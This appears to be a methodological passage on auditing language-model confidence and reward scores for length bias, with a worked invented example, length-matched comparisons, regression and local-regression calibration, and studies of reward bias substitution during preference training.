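| 5 | 10 | Wrong | -3.2 | -0.32 | -2.2 |
| 6 | 10 | Wrong | -4.8 | -0.48 | -3.0 |
| 7 | 40 | Right | -10.4 | -0.26 | -1.8 |
| 8 | 40 | Right | -13.6 | -0.34 | -2.4 |
| 9 | 40 | Wrong | -9.6 | -0.24 | -3.5 |
| 10 | 40 | Wrong | -11.2 | -0.28 | -2.0 |
| 11 | 40 | Wrong | -12.8 | -0.32 | -4.2 |
| 12 | 40 | Wrong | -14.4 | -0.36 | -3.8 |

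### 1. State the property, the span and the rule

The audit starts with a written description of what the score should measure, which tokens it covers and how it combines their scores. In the example, the score should measure whether the answer is factually right, and it is the sum of the scores for every answer token except the end-of-text marker. The description should also include how the developer will use the score, because ranking, training and thresholds go wrong in different ways. For step scores, it should include the type of training label, which determines whether multiplying the scores makes sense.

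Writing down what a score measures and what the developer wants to know can reveal a mismatch before anyone computes anything. For example, a sum of token log-probabilities measures how probable an exact wording is, while the developer wants to know whether the answer is right. The written description cannot show how much that mismatch matters in practice.

### 2. Recompute the conclusion under other rules

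Researchers who save the token scores, not just one score per text, can test another combining rule in seconds without running the model again. The example has six right and six wrong answers, which make 36 right-wrong pairs. The sum ranks the right answer higher in 24 pairs, the mean in 13 and the minimum in 32, for AUROCs of 0.67, 0.36 and 0.89. The developer could therefore use the same token scores to report that confidence is a sign of a right answer, using the sum or minimum, or of a wrong one, using the mean.

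Comparing results across rules can show that a result depends on the rule, but not why. Agreement between rules is only weak evidence that a result is sound, because two rules can share a bias. For example, the sum and the minimum of log-probabilities both tend to fall as a text gets longer. Researchers who try ten rules and report the best one will overstate its accuracy, so they should choose the rule before the test or confirm its accuracy on a second dataset.

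### 3. Compare with length alone

The next check replaces the score with the length of the text. In the example, ranking shorter answers higher gives an AUROC of 0.67 (counting ties as half), the same as ranking by the sum. The developer's result is therefore not evidence that the model's probabilities contain information about correctness.

Published scores often do little better than length alone. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) found that length often matched or beat more sophisticated hallucination detectors. In *HalluCXR* (2026), which tests AI descriptions of chest X-rays, a predictor that used only length had an AUROC of 0.843. Adding confidence and two other features raised it to 0.858.

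*U-Space* (Braun, Loose and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 uncertainty scores on three reasoning models and four benchmarks. Length alone had an average AUROC of 68.6%, higher than all six standard scores that used only the token probabilities of the original response.

The length baseline should allow for a curve, because the hallucination rate does not always rise or fall steadily with length. In the X-ray study, the rate was 59% in the shortest fifth of responses, 35% in the next fifth and 97% in the longest fifth. One model's short outputs had raised the rate in the shortest group.

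A score that performs only as well as length may still be useful, because the two could be correct on different answers. A score can also outperform length and still depend on it.

### 4. Add filler, or rewrite at another length

Long and short answers usually differ in content as well as length. Adding filler changes the length but keeps the content the same, which isolates the effect of length. Suppose the developer appends the same ten-token courtesy phrase to all 12 answers, and each of its tokens has a log-probability of -0.1. Every sum falls by 1.0 and no minimum changes, so the rankings by sum and by minimum stay the same. But the AUROC of the mean rises from 0.36 to 0.53, because the phrase makes up half of each short answer and only a fifth of each long one.

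Padding only one answer in a pair also tests the summed score. Adding the phrase lowers right answer 1 from -3.0 to -4.0, below wrong answer 5 at -3.2.

Filler at the end leaves the earlier token scores unchanged, because the model reads from left to right. Filler in the middle can change every later score, so the researcher has to run the model again. The filler must also be neutral for the property being tested. "I'm fairly sure" is harmless in a test of grammar but not in a test of confidence. Using several phrases of different lengths makes it less likely that one odd phrase decides the result. Braun and colleagues apply the same idea to reasoning models, using irrelevant text to vary the length of the reasoning while keeping the question and answer fixed.

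Rewriting gives more natural text but less control. Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, had five language models answer the same prompts normally, concisely and verbosely, and used reward models to compare the answers with those of a fixed baseline model. Gameability, which measures how much each language model's win rate varied across the three styles, ranged from about 15% to 38% for ten leading reward models. Some of that variation may be legitimate, because a verbose answer can contain more useful information. A person or a separate judge model therefore has to check that the rewritten versions have the same content.

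### 5. Compare texts of similar length

Matching by length keeps the original texts and compares only those of similar length. In the example, 16 pairs contain a right and a wrong answer of the same length. The sum and the mean each rank eight of these pairs correctly, as expected by chance, while the minimum ranks 14 correctly. If the labels were shuffled within each length group, the minimum would rank 14 or more pairs correctly in 8 of the 225 possible arrangements (3.6%).

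Braun and colleagues divided the responses for each model and benchmark into ten equal groups by token count. They computed the AUROC within each group and averaged the results. The table gives the average for selected scores, in percent.

| Score | All responses | Similar lengths only |
|---|---|---|
| Length alone | 68.6 | 52.4 |
| TokUR (five extra runs of the model) | 69.6 | 60.2 |
| Highest token entropy | 67.7 | 62.7 |
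| Mean token entropy | 67.3 | 65.8 |
| Mean negative log-probability | 66.9 | 65.3 |
| DeepConf | 67.8 | 66.0 |
| U-Lens (the new method) | 71.1 | 69.3 |

The mean and maximum entropy scores summarize the same token values, which measure the model's uncertainty about each next token. The maximum performs slightly better on all responses, but the mean performs better by about three points when responses have similar lengths. TokUR outperforms length alone by one point on all responses, but its result drops by more than nine points after length matching. Across all 12 uncertainty scores, the published averages imply that length matching reversed the order of 13 of the 66 pairs, seven of which involve TokUR. Many of the original differences were small.

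Braun and colleagues found that DeepConf, the confidence score Fu and colleagues developed, lost only 1.8 points. Mallappa had found that DeepConf's lowest-window version fell to about chance after a correction for length. The two results do not contradict each other, because Braun and colleagues used much larger models and different benchmarks, and they compared responses to different questions.

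Some conclusions still hold when outputs of similar length are compared. In *Actionable Hallucination Detection* (2026), a detector called the Latent Critic beat an external judge model in all four length groups. In the longest group, its AUROC was 0.955 and the judge's was 0.903. In the longest tenth of the outputs, the scores were 0.865 and 0.803, but that subset had only 31 outputs and error margins of 0.080 and 0.106, so the results are too uncertain to show which is better there.

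If the length groups are too wide, texts within a group still differ in length, but narrowing the groups too far leaves too few texts in each. Within Braun and colleagues' groups, length alone still had an AUROC slightly above 50%. Researchers with little data can instead calculate the correlation between score and length after removing the effect of correctness from both. *The First Token Knows* (2026) did this for a confidence score based on an answer's first token. For Llama, the correlation shrank from -0.16 to -0.02 on one set of questions, but only from -0.23 to -0.18 on another. Correctness therefore explained most of the correlation in the first set but little in the second.

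### 6. Check whether the labels depend on length

The checks so far assume that the labels are right. Santilli and colleagues showed that a score can look accurate because it shares a length bias with the labels.

The clearest warning sign is an error rate that changes sharply with length. In one dataset that *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) analyses, the share of responses with a hallucination rises from 27% in the shortest fifth to 85% in the longest. If one false statement makes a response count as hallucinated, longer responses have more chances to fail. A constant error rate per sentence would produce the same rise if the longest responses were six times as long as the shortest, because $1-0.73^6\approx 0.85$. Labelling each claim separately avoids this length effect.

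An error rate that rises with length can also be real. To check, the developer in the example has a person regrade all 12 answers without seeing their scores. Regrading only the answers on which the score and the label disagree would have favoured the score. Answer 10 was right, but the automatic comparison with a reference had marked it wrong because it was too wordy. After this correction, the AUROC of length alone falls from 0.67 to 0.59, that of the sum falls from 0.67 to 0.60, and that of the minimum rises from 0.89 to 0.94.

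Human graders may also prefer longer answers, so a score's agreement with them does not rule out a shared length bias. Length-corrected metrics have the same problem. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein et al., 2026) cites a test in which a model's length-controlled AlpacaEval win rate varied between 23% and 29% when only the requested length changed.

### 7. Report errors and thresholds by length

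A score that ranks texts of similar length correctly can still fail when a single threshold is applied to all lengths, as the Gemini results showed. Monitors therefore need error rates reported for each length group, along with the threshold and the number of texts used to calculate each rate.

Suppose the developer sends an answer to a person for review when its sum is below -7. With the corrected labels, this rule catches three of the five wrong answers and needlessly sends three of the seven right ones. The problem is that it sends every 40-token answer and no 10-token answer. A cutoff of -2.1 on the minimum catches all five wrong answers and needlessly sends one of the four short right answers and one of the three long ones.

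The developer's original claim fails because the sum gives almost no information beyond length. The claim that the least likely token helps identify wrong answers passes all the checks. But it is based on only 12 answers, and the developer chose both the rule and the cutoff after seeing the scores, so it needs a test on new data.

This check is less precise for small groups. If a monitor flags none of $n$ independent harmless texts, the 95% upper confidence limit on its false positive rate is about $3/n$. That limit is 0.37% for the 812 long harmless prompts in the Gemini study and 6% for a group of 50 texts. Results by length also can't show how a monitor behaves on texts longer than any in the test.

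### Correcting for length by regression

When a score fails these checks, researchers often try to repair it as Vashurin and colleagues did, by subtracting a line fitted to length and keeping the remainder, called the residual. In the invented data, the line for the sum falls by about 0.27 per token. The residuals have an AUROC of 0.50 with the original labels, because the sum contained no information apart from length.

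The same correction can remove real information. Suppose a score equals quality plus a length bias, $s=q+bL$, and quality itself depends on length, $q=cL+e$, where $e$ is the part of quality unrelated to length. Then

$$s=(b+c)L+e.$$

Regressing the score on length estimates the combined slope $b+c$ and subtracts the fitted length effect, leaving the residual $e$. If each extra 100 tokens adds $b=0.1$ from bias and $c=0.2$ from better quality, a 400-token answer scores 0.9 higher on average than a 100-token one. The correction removes the 0.6 that comes from quality along with the 0.3 that comes from bias.

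The scores and lengths of ordinary texts are not enough to separate $b$ from $c$. Quality labels can help, and Vashurin and colleagues use them to add the quality trend back. In their data, the quality of news summaries rose slightly with length, and the correction improved their uncertainty scores by at most 0.03 on a scale where 1 is perfect. In translation, the correction made almost no difference to a score based on the similarity of several sampled outputs, which already hardly depended on length. If a correction greatly changes a score that hardly depends on length, it is probably making the score worse.

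The effect of filler on the score gives another estimate of $b$, because filler adds length without adding quality. The estimate is imperfect because a reward model may penalize irrelevant text more than the extra length of a normal answer.

### Local-regression reward calibration

A straight line fits poorly if the bias is strong for short responses and levels off for long ones. Huang, Qiu and colleagues instead estimate the average reward separately around each length. They assume that a reward model's score for a response $x$ of $|x|$ characters has two parts, true quality and a bias that depends only on length:

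$$r(x)=r^*(x)+b(|x|).$$

For each response, the method takes a set share of the data with the closest lengths, often a third, and fits a line that gives the nearest lengths the most weight. The height of the line at the response's own length is the expected reward, $\hat r(|x|)$. The method then repeats the fit several times, with less weight on outliers. The calibrated difference between two responses is

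$$r(x_1)-r(x_2)-\left[\hat r(|x_1|)-\hat r(|x_2|)\right].$$

Suppose a 400-character response has a reward of 1.0 and a 1,200-character response to the same prompt has a reward of 1.5. If responses of about those lengths average 0.8 and 1.6, subtracting the averages gives calibrated scores of 0.2 and -0.1, so the shorter response ranks higher.

The central assumption is that true quality does not depend on length, so any trend in the rewards with length is bias. This assumption requires $c = 0$ in the previous formula.

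On RewardBench, which measures how often a reward model prefers the better of two responses, calibration raised the scores of 33 reward models by an average of 2.93 points. The 3.11-point gain in the paper's abstract is for local regression applied on top of a fixed length penalty. The worst result was a loss of about one point. Calibration reversed more preferences in models whose rewards depended more on length, with a rank correlation of 0.84.

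Always choosing the shorter response on RewardBench, however, gives 60% accuracy. The average gain was also largest, at 3.14 points, when the method subtracted 1.4 times the estimated bias, which makes the reward favour short responses. Some of the improvement may therefore arise because the correct responses in RewardBench tend to be shorter.

A second experiment used the calibrated rewards to choose preferred and rejected responses for DPO training. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, in percent.

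| Language model, reward model | Original reward | Fixed length penalty | Local regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, FsfairX | 41.8 | 50.0 | 51.4 |
| Llama-3-8B, GRM | 41.0 | 48.4 | 50.5 |
| Gemma 2 9B, FsfairX | 62.8 | 67.5 | 69.5 |
| Gemma 2 9B, GRM | 63.2 | 66.3 | 70.5 |

Local regression did best in every row, but a simple penalty of 0.001 per character achieved more than half of the gain in three of them. Local regression has the advantage of adapting to each reward model's scale. On one reward model, the same penalty left gameability at 37.8%, while local regression cut it to 11.8%.

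If the assumption fails, users can adjust how much of the estimated bias the method subtracts, but choosing the amount still requires knowing how length and quality are related. Lamparth and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which two other methods each reduced the length dependence of reward models, but also lowered overall accuracy and more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where annotators preferred the longer response.

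### When correcting one bias shifts another

A corrected reward can look unbiased on a fixed set of responses and still have bad effects once a language model trains on it. Lamparth and colleagues argue that removing one bias can redirect the training pressure toward another feature that the reward model scores highly. They call this reward bias substitution.

In their main experiment, they used GRPO to train four Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct models at each of three settings, which subtracted 0, 4 or 8 reward points per 100 tokens. MMLU is a multiple-choice knowledge test, while TriviaQA offers no answer options.

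| | Before training | No penalty | 4 points | 8 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| MMLU accuracy (%) | 60 | 61 | 61 | 62 |
| TriviaQA accuracy (%) | 56 | 56 | 52 | 41 |
| Average stated confidence (%) | 81 | 80 | 82 | 84 |
| AUROC of stated confidence | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |

The penalty shortened responses as intended, but the models became less accurate on open questions and slightly more confident with the larger penalty. Training without the penalty had neither effect. Sycophancy, measured by how often a model changed its answer after a user objected, did not change significantly.

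The loss of accuracy is better established than its cause. Lamparth and colleagues infer from other studies that reward models favour confident wording and that a length penalty removes hedges such as "probably". They did not test whether the reward model scored these responses higher for their confidence. Stated confidence rose by only four points while accuracy fell by 15, so the penalty may instead have removed something useful. The 95% interval for the lowest accuracy is also wide (29% to 52%), and the experiment used one language model and one reward model.

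A theoretical example in the paper shows why a fixed test set can miss such effects. Responses have three features, length, confidence and quality, each with a variance of 1. The reward model adds up all three, although only quality matters, and the correction removes length. If $\rho_{LC}$ and $\rho_{LQ}$ are the correlations of length with confidence and with quality in the reference model's responses, the correction changes the averages after training by

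$$\Delta_{\text{confidence}}=-\frac{\rho_{LC}}{\beta},\qquad \Delta_{\text{quality}}=-\frac{\rho_{LQ}}{\beta},$$

where $\beta$ controls how close training keeps the model to the reference. If the reference model hedges more in long answers, $\rho_{LC}$ is negative and the correction raises confidence. If its long answers are better, $\rho_{LQ}$ is positive and the correction lowers quality.

Neither correlation depends on the test set. Lamparth and colleagues construct four reference models that all give identical results on the same test set, even when true quality is known perfectly. The correction works without side effects for one model, works but also affects confidence for another, and lowers quality for the other two. The proof requires test responses that do not come from the reference model. If the responses do come from it, researchers can in principle reweight them to estimate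 the effect of training, but the estimate is unreliable if training leads to responses that the reference model rarely produces.

The same paper retested local-regression calibration by choosing the best of 64 responses to each prompt with five reward models. On AlpacaEval prompts, calibration reduced the average absolute correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037 across all responses, but raised it slightly, from 0.103 to 0.116, among responses to the same prompt. For one small reward model, the same-prompt correlation went from 0.088 to -0.228, so scores that had slightly favored long responses now favored short ones more strongly.

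This can happen because the overall trend mixes differences between prompts with differences between responses to one prompt. Suppose rewards rise by 0.3 per 100 characters overall but by only 0.1 among responses to the same prompt. Subtracting 0.3 leaves a slope of -0.2 among the responses that best-of-N compares. The practical damage was limited. Calibrated choices won between 48.2% and 51.2% of length-controlled comparisons against the original ones. On school mathematics problems, accuracy fell by 3.6 points for one reward model and by at most 0.6 for the others. An alternative correction, from a paper that shares three authors with this one, did better on average. It removes a direction in the reward model's activations that separates long from short responses to the same prompt.

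The original bias can also persist. Lamparth and colleagues point to the length-penalized DPO models of Park and colleagues. On responses those models wrote, length still explained 19% to 37% of the variance in the implicit reward in 11 of 12 settings, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.44 to 0.61 if the relation is linear. Without a penalty, the implicit reward was only weakly related to length on the training data but substantially related to it on the models' own responses, so a test on the training data would have missed most of the bias.

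Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published works on reducing bias in preference training and found that none reported enough information to rule out substitution. They recommend using the corrected reward in best-of-N selection or a short training run, with at least two different reference models. Researchers should then measure accuracy, length, stated confidence and sycophancy in the resulting responses. These measurements can't rule out substitution involving other features.
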